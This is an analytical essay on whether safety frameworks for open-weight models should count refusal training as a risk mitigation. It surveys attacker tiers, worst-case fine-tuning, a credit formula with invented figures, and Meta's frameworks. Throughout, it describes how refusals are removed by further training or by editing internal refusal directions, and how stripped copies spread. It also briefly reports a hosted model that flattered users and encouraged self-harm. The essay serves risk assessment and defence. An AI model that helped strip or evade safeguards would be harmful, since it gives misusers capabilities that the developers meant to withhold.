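# Whether open-weight safety frameworks should credit refusal training as a risk mitigation

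## What refusal training does, and what it means for a framework to credit it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Meta, the Chinese company Z.AI and others have released open-weight language models. Before a release, developers usually give the model refusal training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. This training changes how the model answers, but anyone who has the parameters can undo it with further training.

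Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how the company will measure the danger of a new model, how much danger it will accept, and what it will do when a model exceeds that level. Safeguards count in a model's favour under these frameworks. It is harder to decide how much refusals should count in an open-weight model, because the people a developer worries about most have a reason to remove the refusals.

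### Weights, and why a release is final

A language model consists mostly of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they hold what the model has learned. Publishing them therefore lets other people reuse, modify or adapt the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. Producing the weights takes far more resources than copying them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. Its file takes up 60.8 GiB, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 GB.

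Once such a file is public, the developer cannot get it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served only from its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working and spreading.

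Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again after that. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, so if it underestimated the risk, it may not find out. The estimate made before release therefore matters a great deal, as does every assumption behind it.

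### Declining is different from not knowing

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes text, often trillions of words and word fragments, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge during this stage. Post-training, a much smaller stage, then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants.

Refusal training is part of post-training and takes a few forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In newer methods, an AI system gives that feedback based on written principles. OpenAI used one such method, which it calls deliberative alignment, to teach the gpt-oss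 models to refuse.

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline, but the chemistry or biology it learned in pretraining is still in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of large AI developers, says that current safety training methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes findings that a small set of directions in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses, and that researchers can switch refusals off by altering those directions, with minimal effect on the model's other abilities. These findings suggest that refusal and knowledge are separate inside the model.

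The Forum's report uses this difference to classify safeguards. Capability limitation aims to keep a model from having dangerous knowledge or skills. Behavioural alignment, which includes refusal training, leaves that knowledge in place and shapes what the model does with it. The main example of capability limitation is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents from the pretraining data. OpenAI also did some filtering for gpt-oss, aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

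Capability limitation can fail too. A user can supply the missing information in a prompt or train it back into the model. Filtering may also not work well in the first place. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers found it ineffective in gpt-oss, although other teams have had clear success with it. The Forum also counts "unlearning", a family of methods that try to delete specific knowledge after training, as capability limitation because of its aim, but warns that a small amount of further training may restore the knowledge. The Forum's classes therefore describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, and its durability has to be tested separately.

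### What travels with the download

The Forum lists three more classes. A developer that hosts its own model can use all five, but it loses many of them if it publishes the weights.

| Class of safeguard | Examples | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filtering training data, unlearning | Travels inside the weights |
| Behavioural alignment | Refusal training | Travels inside the weights, until someone trains it away |
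| Detection and intervention | Filters on prompts and answers, monitoring for misuse | Stays on the developer's servers; a filter shipped with the model works only if the user keeps it on |
| Access control | Identity checks, account bans, staged rollout | Works up to the day of release, then lapses |
| Supporting ecosystem | Sharing threat information, better screening of DNA orders | Operates outside the model and continues as before |

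Access control can still help before the weights are published. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it had vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Filters are worth shipping too. Tse and colleagues think they help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users, even though anyone with the weights can trivially disable them.

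On a hosted service, refusals are one layer among several. If a user talks the model out of a refusal, a filter may catch the answer, and if the filter misses it, the developer may notice the pattern and close the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this defence in depth and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together, none of which is fully effective alone. A downloaded model lacks most of the other layers. Tse and colleagues go further, writing that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release.

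That is slightly too strong, because filtered training data also keeps its effect. But the two safeguards enter a risk estimate differently. Testers strip out the refusals before probing the model for dangerous capability. If filtering has worked, they will find less of it, so their measurement already reflects the filtering. Because the testers remove refusals by design, someone has to decide separately how much refusals should lower the estimate, if at all.

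### The step at which credit enters

Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine name conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. Put together with the Forum's account, the usual order is:

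1. Testers measure the pre-mitigation risk, meaning the risk that the model would pose with no safeguards in place.
2. The developer compares the result with a risk threshold, a level that triggers required measures.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer applies mitigations.
4. The developer judges the residual risk, meaning what remains once the safeguards count. **Credit enters here.**
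5. Someone with authority decides whether to release the model.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, typically bases its assessments on a version of the model without safety mitigations. Two named executives use those assessments to assign a risk level, and a separate assessment of residual risk follows before the decision. Google DeepMind likewise defines its critical capability levels as the points at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures".

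Credit is the amount by which a framework lowers its estimate of a model's risk because a safeguard is present. Leaving other safeguards aside, the relation is:

residual risk = pre-mitigation risk − credit for refusals

Few frameworks quantify anything like this. Most use categories and give credit by lowering the category, for example from "high" to "moderate". The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model residual risk more explicitly. Their models can draw on how much effort it takes to get round a safeguard, and on experts' estimates of who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how much time they would spend. Both kinds of information are in dispute for refusals in open-weight models.

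The measurement at step 1 also needs more care for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals and then train the model for the harmful task. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to do worst-case testing, which measures the capability a well-resourced actor could extract through such training rather than the capability of the model as released.

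A framework can also credit refusal training unintentionally at step 1, if the testers run the version of the model that refuses. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge. Some risk-tier definitions make this possible. Microsoft's framework, as *Common Elements* quotes it, places a model in the lowest risk tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it does not respond to queries about such attacks. Refusals could lead to a low rating under that wording, depending on which version of the model the testers use.

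### When credit changes a decision

If a model stays below the framework's threshold with its refusals removed, the developer can release it regardless of how much credit refusal training gets. Credit can change the outcome only if the model would exceed the threshold without refusals and the credit is large enough to bring it back below.

OpenAI's gpt-oss release is a case of the first kind. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs robust safeguards before deployment. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b as released did not reach that level, then examined whether an attacker could raise it to that level. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. These versions still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI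 model that was below "High" in both areas. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the threshold. OpenAI may well have been right to train gpt-oss to refuse, but the threshold decision would have been the same without any credit for those refusals.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the test behind it. OpenAI's use of its own training systems is reassuring, because they are better than what most attackers have. But methods for getting more out of a given model keep improving, and attackers can apply new ones to weights that have already been released.

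Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reached a similar result in 2026 with a different kind of threshold. For its Inkling models, it mainly assessed marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous capabilities. The variants gave no new uplift (added ability to cause harm) on weapons or cyber tasks and remained comparable to open models that anyone could already download. The release therefore did not need credit for refusal training either. The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier of capability.

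For the other kind of case, suppose a developer working under Meta's rules has a model that it rates "high" for biological risk before mitigation, and wants to publish the weights. The rules permit deployment only if validated mitigations bring the risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model. Account bans and server-side filters won't be there once the weights are published, and the rating already reflects any filtering of the training data, so the refusals have to make up the whole difference between "high" and "moderate". The same model may qualify if the refusals count at the strength they showed in testing, but if they count for nothing, it stays at "high" and the developer cannot release it in this form.

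There are three positions on how much credit the developer should give refusals in released weights. Full credit means counting them at their measured strength. Partial credit means counting them at a discount, as a safeguard against casual misuse, harmful use by people who will not or cannot alter a model themselves. No credit means counting them at zero, so the model has to meet the threshold with its refusals removed.

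## The arguments for full, partial and no credit, and a risk model that separates them

Proponents of full, partial and no credit can all accept that a released model refuses most dangerous requests by default, and that a person with some skill can remove the refusals. They disagree mainly about how much of the expected harm would come from people whom refusals stop.

### Full credit: the released model refuses, and changing it takes work

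The argument for counting refusals at their measured strength is that most people run a model unmodified, so the behaviour its developer trained into it governs most of its use. A developer that ignores a working safeguard will therefore overstate the residual risk, and may withhold a useful model as a result. Withholding it would lose benefits that Tse and colleagues list for open weights, such as helping organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect.

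Changing the default also takes work, and work puts people off. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a model of how this happens. They start with the chance that a novice causes large-scale harm after a given number of hours with an AI assistant that answers everything. They then add the hours that the novice would spend getting round the safeguards:

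p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the novice gets answered, Q is the number the novice gets answered per hour without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The chance of success is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. With safeguards, the novice needs more hours to reach the same chance of success. The model also includes an estimate of how long would-be attackers will keep trying. Some of them give up with each added hour, so a safeguard can earn credit even if it can be broken.

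This is a good account of why effort matters, but Clymer and colleagues wrote it for a model that the developer hosts, and it applies poorly to released weights. On a hosted service, the time spent on evasion keeps growing because filters catch some attempts and the developer bans accounts and patches the tricks that work. Someone who removes the refusals from downloaded weights only has to do it once. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. If removal took a day (an invented figure), it would lengthen a two-week attempt by about 7%, which seems unlikely to deter many people who were ready to spend the two weeks. Their safety case also relies on the premise that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which no longer holds once the weights are public.

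Defaults are also less stable than the argument requires. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for other purposes, and standard evaluations often did not detect the change.

### Partial credit: many would-be misusers cannot or will not alter a model

Partial credit keeps the idea that effort deters, but applies it only to people who are unable or unwilling to make the effort. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use an open-weight model's dangerous capabilities into four tiers:

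- **Ordinary users** do not alter weights. They rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of refusing) and other ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** have a single machine's worth of computing and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- **Professional teams** have the engineering capacity to fine-tune a whole model and build larger systems around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data, money and computing comparable to a developer's own.

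Refusals plausibly prevent much of the misuse by ordinary users but little of the misuse by everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar judgement about the filters that some developers ship with a model. Removing refusals takes more work than switching off a filter, so the case for giving refusals some credit should be at least as strong as the case for crediting filters. Similarly, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that methods meant to make open models resist harmful fine-tuning can help against some misuse, but that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse them.

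A model may also help unskilled people most, since an experienced virologist already knows much of what it could teach. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. In its policy, Google DeepMind expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If most of the added danger comes from beginners, and refusals stop them, even a fragile safeguard could remove a good part of that danger.

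A "beginner" may lack technical sophistication or prior knowledge of the field. Zhang's own taxonomy treats these as separate attributes, because a person can be new to biology and a good programmer. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little experience in the relevant domain of harm and less than $30,000 to spend, and plenty of people who know how to fine-tune a language model would fit that description. Conversely, a trained biologist may have no idea how to alter a model, and refusals might stop that person, who is more dangerous than most. Partial credit therefore depends on evidence about one skill, altering models.

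### No credit: capable actors can remove refusals, and one modified copy serves everyone

A few capable and determined people may account for most of the danger from the harms that frameworks focus on most. They have the strongest motive to remove refusals and usually the means. Thinking Machines takes this view, writing that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is consistent with this view. It calls for worst-case testing and warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released them openly, even with safeguards.

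So far, refusals still work against ordinary users, but redistribution removes much of that protection too. Tse and colleagues point out that people with few resources do not need to alter a model themselves, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. They think this interaction between tiers matters more than any single tier. Once someone has published a modified copy, E(r) in the notation of Clymer and colleagues falls, for everyone else, to the time it takes to find and download a file.

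Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe a cycle in which people alter a model, upload the result, download each other's versions and alter them again. The developer evaluated only the original, and that evaluation is weak evidence of how the altered versions behave.

An ordinary user still has to know that modified copies exist, find one that works and have a computer that can run it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced groups. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can also take down models modified for harmful purposes, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an available mitigation. Takedowns slow the spread of a modified copy but do not remove it from machines that already have it. Because the release is permanent,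 it seems reasonable to ask the developer to plan for modified copies to circulate, and to give little weight to the period before they appear.

### A formula for the credit

A simple risk model makes it easier to see where the positions differ. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the risk of an attack scenario from the number of people who attempt it, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. For a single kind of harm, the calculation can be shorter. Let N be the size of a group of actors, and let q be the chance that one member both attempts the harm and succeeds through uplift from a model that refuses nothing. If each event does damage D, the pre-mitigation risk is D·Σ(N·q), summed over the groups.

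Now let s be the share of a group whom refusals stop. The risk that remains is D·Σ(N·q·(1 − s)). The credit that refusals earn, as a fraction of the pre-mitigation risk, is then:

**C = Σ(N·q·s) / Σ(N·q)**

residual risk = pre-mitigation risk × (1 − C)

The damage D cancels out, and so does any error that multiplies every q by the same amount. The formula therefore depends only on the relative danger of the groups. This helps because nobody has a good estimate of the absolute chance that someone will carry out a biological attack.

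C is the average of s across groups, weighted by the harm expected from each group. If s is the same in every group, C equals s whatever the other inputs are. Full credit depends on this assumption, so a model that declines 95% of harmful test requests gets a credit of 95%. Under partial credit, s falls as skill rises. Giving no credit is justified if s is close to zero, or soon will be, in the groups that account for most of the expected harm.

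The formula treats a person as either stopped or not, although a refusal may only slow someone down. It also has no term for one group helping another, so it can only represent redistribution as a lower value of s for the people who download modified copies.

### A worked example

All the inputs below are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. The casual group matches the ordinary users in Tse and colleagues' classification, the skilled group matches their skilled developers, and the professional group combines their two upper tiers.

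| Group | N | q, catastrophic harm | q, lesser harm | s, before modified copies | s, once copies circulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Skilled | 90 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Professional | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

For catastrophic harm, N·q is 0.09 for the casual group, 0.09 for the skilled group and 0.5 for the professionals, for a total of 0.68. Refusals remove 0.8 × 0.09 from the casual group's share and 0.1 × 0.09 from the skilled group's, which is 0.081 in total. The credit is 0.081 / 0.68, about **12%**.

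The professionals make up 1% of the population but account for 74% of the expected harm, and refusals stop none of them. Even perfect refusals against the other two groups would therefore earn a credit of only 26%. Refusals look far better by head count, since they stop 729 of the 1,000 people. The argument from defaults goes wrong for catastrophic harm because it relies on the share of users stopped rather than the share of expected harm prevented.

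Once modified copies circulate, refusals stop a fifth of the casual group and nobody else, so the credit falls to 0.018 / 0.68, or about **3%**.

For a lesser harm, such as a simple scam, an ordinary person may do nearly as well as a professional, so group size matters more. N·q is 9 for the casual group, 1.8 for the skilled group and 0.2 for the professionals, for a total of 11. Refusals remove 7.38 of this total, which gives a credit of about **67%**. Modified copies would cut the credit to about 16%.

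These results depend heavily on the inputs, and the most important inputs are open to argument. If the model helps beginners more than the table assumes, and the casual group's q for catastrophic harm is ten times higher, at 0.001, the credit rises from 12% to 49%. If the original values hold but 30% of the professionals are weapons experts who cannot alter a model, so that refusals stop them, the credit is 34%. Both changes favour partial credit, but modified copies reduce the credit to 12% and 3% respectively. In this example, at least, the speed and reach of redistribution matter more than the skills of the original population.

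### Why credit belongs to a particular harm and a particular actor

A developer might prefer to calculate one credit figure for the whole model. In the example, pooling the two harms and counting incidents gives 64%, because lesser harms are much more common. Applying that figure to catastrophic harm would overstate what refusals achieve by a factor of more than five. A developer makes the same mistake, less visibly, by using an average refusal rate over a broad set of test prompts to support a claim about biological weapons.

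Averaging over people causes a similar problem, because risk thresholds often concern a particular kind of attacker. In the policies that Zhang surveyed, Amazon's biological and chemical threshold refers to someone without expertise in the subject, while Anthropic's policy covers both people with basic technical backgrounds and moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The overall 12% in the example is the wrong figure for a threshold about either the casual group or professionals. The relevant figure for the casual group is 80% before modified copies appear and 20% afterwards, and for professionals it is zero.

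Setting credit this way requires a developer to state whom it is worried about, and many do not. Zhang found several policies that describe no attacker at all, and others that use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such policies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, explains why this matters so much for open models: their risk depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders the developer does not control.

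### Why a 12% reduction rarely changes a risk category

Risk categories tend to be wide. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines a likelihood scale in which each level covers a tenfold range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A 12% credit multiplies the estimate by 0.88, which moves it down a level only if it started less than about 14% above the lower boundary. If estimates are spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, this happens about one time in eighteen. A 67% credit would move the estimate down a level nearly half the time, and only a credit of more than 90% is certain to.

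*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If refusals removed 12% of that increase, the risk would fall to about 1.4%, and the difference is surely smaller than the error in the forecast.

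The experts did expect some safeguards to help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, their estimates returned close to the baseline under a package that combined closed weights, protections against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of customers and orders at companies that make synthetic DNA. Because the package included closed weights, the result does not support crediting refusals in a model that anyone can download.

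Some frameworks do not define their categories by probability. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, for instance, defined "high" and "moderate" by how much uplift a model provides towards a threat scenario. A population average fits this kind of definition even less well, because a professional who has removed the refusals gets the same uplift however many casual users the refusals have stopped.

### Would zero credit discourage refusal training?

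A framework can require refusal training without crediting it. If it neither required nor credited the training, a developer short of time might skip it and lose the large reduction in lesser harms. Under such a requirement, the developer would have to train the model to refuse before releasing it, but would still count those refusals at zero when comparing the model with a catastrophic-risk threshold. Tse and colleagues do roughly this in their lowest-risk category, where the risk has to be acceptable even for uncensored variants and baseline safety practices remain compulsory. Thinking Machines gave its Inkling models safety training even though it did not rely on refusals as a durable safeguard, which suggests that credit is not the only reason to do the training, but one company's choice is weak evidence about others.

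One weakness of a bare requirement is that a developer can meet it with the cheapest training that passes. A minimum score on refusal tests would help. Zero credit may also encourage work on more durable measures, such as filtering the training data, because a developer that wants a lower risk rating has to reduce the risk that testers find after they remove the refusals.

### Closed models have the same weakness, but a different remedy

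Refusal training can be undone in closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. If closed models still get credit for refusal training, denying it to open models may seem inconsistent.

The two cases differ in what the developer can do afterwards. A developer that hosts its model can still update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, as Toh and Jain note. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard on a hosted model, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer committed to responding within one month would be in time. A developer that has released the weights has no equivalent response. The simulation's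 inputs were only examples, so the three months should not be taken as a forecast.

Thinking Machines ranks the options in the same order. It considers hosted fine-tuning riskier than letting people prompt a model but less risky than releasing the weights, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound. The objection is valid against a provider that sells fine-tuning and fails to monitor it, and refusals in that provider's models deserve less credit too.

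Gomes argues more broadly that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives may displace risk instead of reducing it, because people may turn to unofficial channels or to providers outside Western regulation. The evidence is mostly indirect, and includes the smuggling of export-controlled chips and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what a would-be attacker would do if a dangerous model stayed unreleased. Even if Gomes is right, the argument supports accepting more risk openly or building better alternatives, but it doesn't justify recording refusals as stronger than they are. Gomes assumes that people can remove guardrails cheaply, and looks for protection in the chips that run the models.

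### Marginal risk is a separate argument

A developer may also argue that its refusals hardly matter because people can already download something just as dangerous. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling this way. If q measures uplift beyond what is already available, the claim is that q is close to zero in every group. The pre-mitigation risk is then small, and crediting refusals would reduce it only slightly. This can be a good reason to release a model, but it doesn't depend on giving refusals any credit.

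Existing models with their refusals removed are a sensible baseline for a fair comparison, provided that the developer also removes refusals from its new model before testing it. If the developer left those refusals in place, the comparison would indirectly credit them.

Closed models are a more doubtful baseline because their providers can monitor attackers and cut off their access, so a closed model can be as capable as an open one without posing the same risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still includes closed models among the alternatives against which to measure marginal risk, and there is usually a closed model stronger than the open one being assessed. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed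 ones in cyber capabilities.

The baseline also rises with every release. The same *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which developers add one small marginal risk to another until the total is unacceptable. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 10%, each increase might look modest, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6. A developer can guard against this by setting a fixed limit on total risk alongside the comparison with the baseline, and measuring the model against it with refusals removed.

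## What Meta's published frameworks say about refusals

Meta publishes the risk thresholds it applies before releasing a model. Because it also publishes the weights of some models, its rules have to account for refusals that other people can remove. The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves open how much such refusals count. Its replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, contains one passage that suggests giving them almost no credit and another that can support giving them full credit. By October 2026, Meta was citing a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

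### The 2025 framework

Meta built the 2025 framework around six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome it wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone might bring it about. In one scenario, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex chemical and biological work. In another, a well-resourced group of experts produces a high-impact biological agent. A model's risk level depended on how much it would help with any of these scenarios:

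- **Critical** ("stop development"): the model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context.
- **High** ("do not release"): the model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out.
- **Moderate** ("release"): the model gives no significant uplift.

At this level, Meta paired "Do not release" with a measure to implement mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate, after which it could presumably release the model. Elsewhere in the same text, Meta wrote that it would not release a model externally if its evaluations put the model at "high". The two passages are compatible if Meta rates the model again after mitigation, but the framework did not describe a second rating.

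Meta gave four examples of mitigations: fine-tuning, misuse filtering with response protocols, sanctions screening with geogating (blocking access by country), and staged release. Fine-tuning, which presumably includes refusal training, is the only one that changes the weights. Meta did not say whether any of these counts for less when people can download the model. A team could therefore have trained a model rated "high" risk to refuse, judged the remaining risk moderate, and published the weights without clearly breaking any rule in the text.

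The testing rules would not necessarily have caught this. Meta promised to test models with the kinds of tools and scaffolding (software built around a model to extend its abilities) that an attacker might use. That could include fine-tuning, but Meta did not mention it or require testers to remove refusals before rating a model. The framework provided for testing how well mitigations withstood jailbreaks and other attacks only for models that Meta was not considering for external release, and not for those that outsiders would be able to alter.

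Meta's definition of a full release covered both pre-trained and fine-tuned versions, and the 2026 framework defines an open release the same way. A pre-trained version has not been through refusal training, so if Meta publishes one alongside the fine-tuned version, an attacker can use it without having to remove any refusals. Any credit for refusal training therefore depends on Meta keeping the pre-trained version private, which neither framework requires.

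### How critics read it, and how narrow "uniquely" was

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that appeared just after Meta published the 2025 text, interprets Meta as mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that it would make such a model reasonably resistant to jailbreaks if it offered access through its own servers. On that reading, refusals in released weights would earn no credit. The inference is reasonable given the words "do not release", but it relies more on Meta's judgement than on the wording, because Meta's framework listed fine-tuning as a mitigation and did not exclude it for open releases.

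The post also criticized the framework for giving no details on risk assessment. Meta had conceded part of this in a footnote, writing that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive measures of uplift. Experts would discuss the evidence, and senior managers would approve the final assessment. This may have been the honest position in early 2025, but it meant that an outsider could not tell how much, if at all, a model's refusals had lowered its rating.

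The "uniquely enable" test was narrow. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a model reached the critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies had equally dangerous models and either was enough for an attack, neither model would be critical under this test, because attackers could use the other.

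The "high" level, which required only significant uplift, could apply to some of these cases. But Meta measured uplift against existing resources, including existing AI models, which is the argument from marginal risk again. The forum post calls this a loophole, since Meta could deploy a dangerous model if another model was already dangerous in the same ways.

The post's author also thought that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development. It could narrow the "proposed deployment context" or cite mitigations so aggressive that they would make the model safe but much less useful. For an open-weight model, narrowing the context could mean keeping the weights private, which would be a good result for anyone worried about misuse of downloaded weights. The objection is more serious for a developer that wants to keep building a dangerous model than for one deciding whether to publish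 it.

### What changed in April 2026

The 2026 framework is longer and more specific. It adds loss of control over AI systems as a third area of risk, commits Meta to publishing a report on its risk assessment with each frontier release, and gives example pass marks for some tests. The changes that matter most for refusals are these:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for "high" | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
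| Response to "high" | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", if validated mitigations reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model |
| Version of the model that Meta rates | Not stated | Typically the version without safety mitigations |
| Testing mitigations against attacks | Only for models not intended for external release | For models generally |
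| Attackers who retrain the model | Not mentioned | Considered for open weights and fine-tuning services |

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a "material factor" in an outcome. A model can be a material factor even if a rival model would have served just as well, so this definition addresses much of the objection to "uniquely". Meta still uses the older phrase in one part of the critical level, which covers a model whose deployment could uniquely enable a scenario when Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context. A model also reaches the critical level if its continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario.

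Meta has only partly fixed the problem that existing models can make a new one look less risky. Its list covers only catastrophic outcomes that existing tools and resources can't produce. In 2026 Meta excluded general-purpose AI from those tools and resources, so the spread of capable models no longer removes an outcome from the list. However, its definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models, so a new model could show little uplift because an older one already provides the same help.

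Mitigations matter more now that the stated response to "high" has changed from "do not release" to conditional release. Meta explains in its change log that all the thresholds now allow it to proceed once validated mitigations reduce the risk enough, though the 2025 text may have already implied this. The 2026 text therefore gives less support to the forum author's inference that Meta would keep dangerous weights private. That inference now depends on what Meta accepts as validation for a model that anyone can retrain.

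Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new framework, says that the same standards apply to open, closed and API deployments (where outside developers reach the model through Meta's servers). The protections it describes are filtering of training data, safety training, guardrails in products and automated monitoring of live traffic. A common standard is reasonable if it concerns the risk that remains after protections are applied, but an open release has to meet it without the guardrails and the monitoring.

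The announcement also describes a change in how Meta trains its models to refuse. Meta trained earlier models to handle particular scenarios one at a time, by refusing or by directing the user to a trusted source. For Muse Spark, the model announced alongside the framework, Meta wrote its guidelines as testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them. Meta expects this to help in situations nobody anticipated. The model may well refuse unfamiliar requests more reliably as a result, but Meta does not claim that the new refusals are harder to train away.

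### The attacker who keeps training the model

Meta's general account of evaluation and mitigation contains the passage that most limits credit for refusals. Meta wants its mitigations to withstand attacks that are realistic for the deployment strategy and threat scenario. When testing them, it assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities fit the kind of deployment. For a closed deployment, these attackers use the model through an API and try to get around its refusals with prompts. For open weights or a fine-tuning service, Meta would also consider attackers "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training".

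Meta makes similar assumptions when it first rates a model. If it is considering an open release, it will test the worst case by training the model in the relevant field of harm, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Meta adds that its methods may include fine-tuning a model to be "refusal-free". This wording is a little odd because Meta commits to the capability training but only allows for the removal of refusals. A tester would probably need to do both, since any remaining refusals would lower the score.

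Under Meta's cybersecurity rules, the same model could be rated "moderate or lower" as a hosted product and "high" as a download, because for an open release Meta also measures the model's hacking capabilities after fine-tuning. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and scores each one by the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that stays below 75% in every category is "moderate or lower". A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally "high" until Meta has tested it on harder tasks. Completing a realistic attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off any standard alarm, for example, would confirm the "high" rating.

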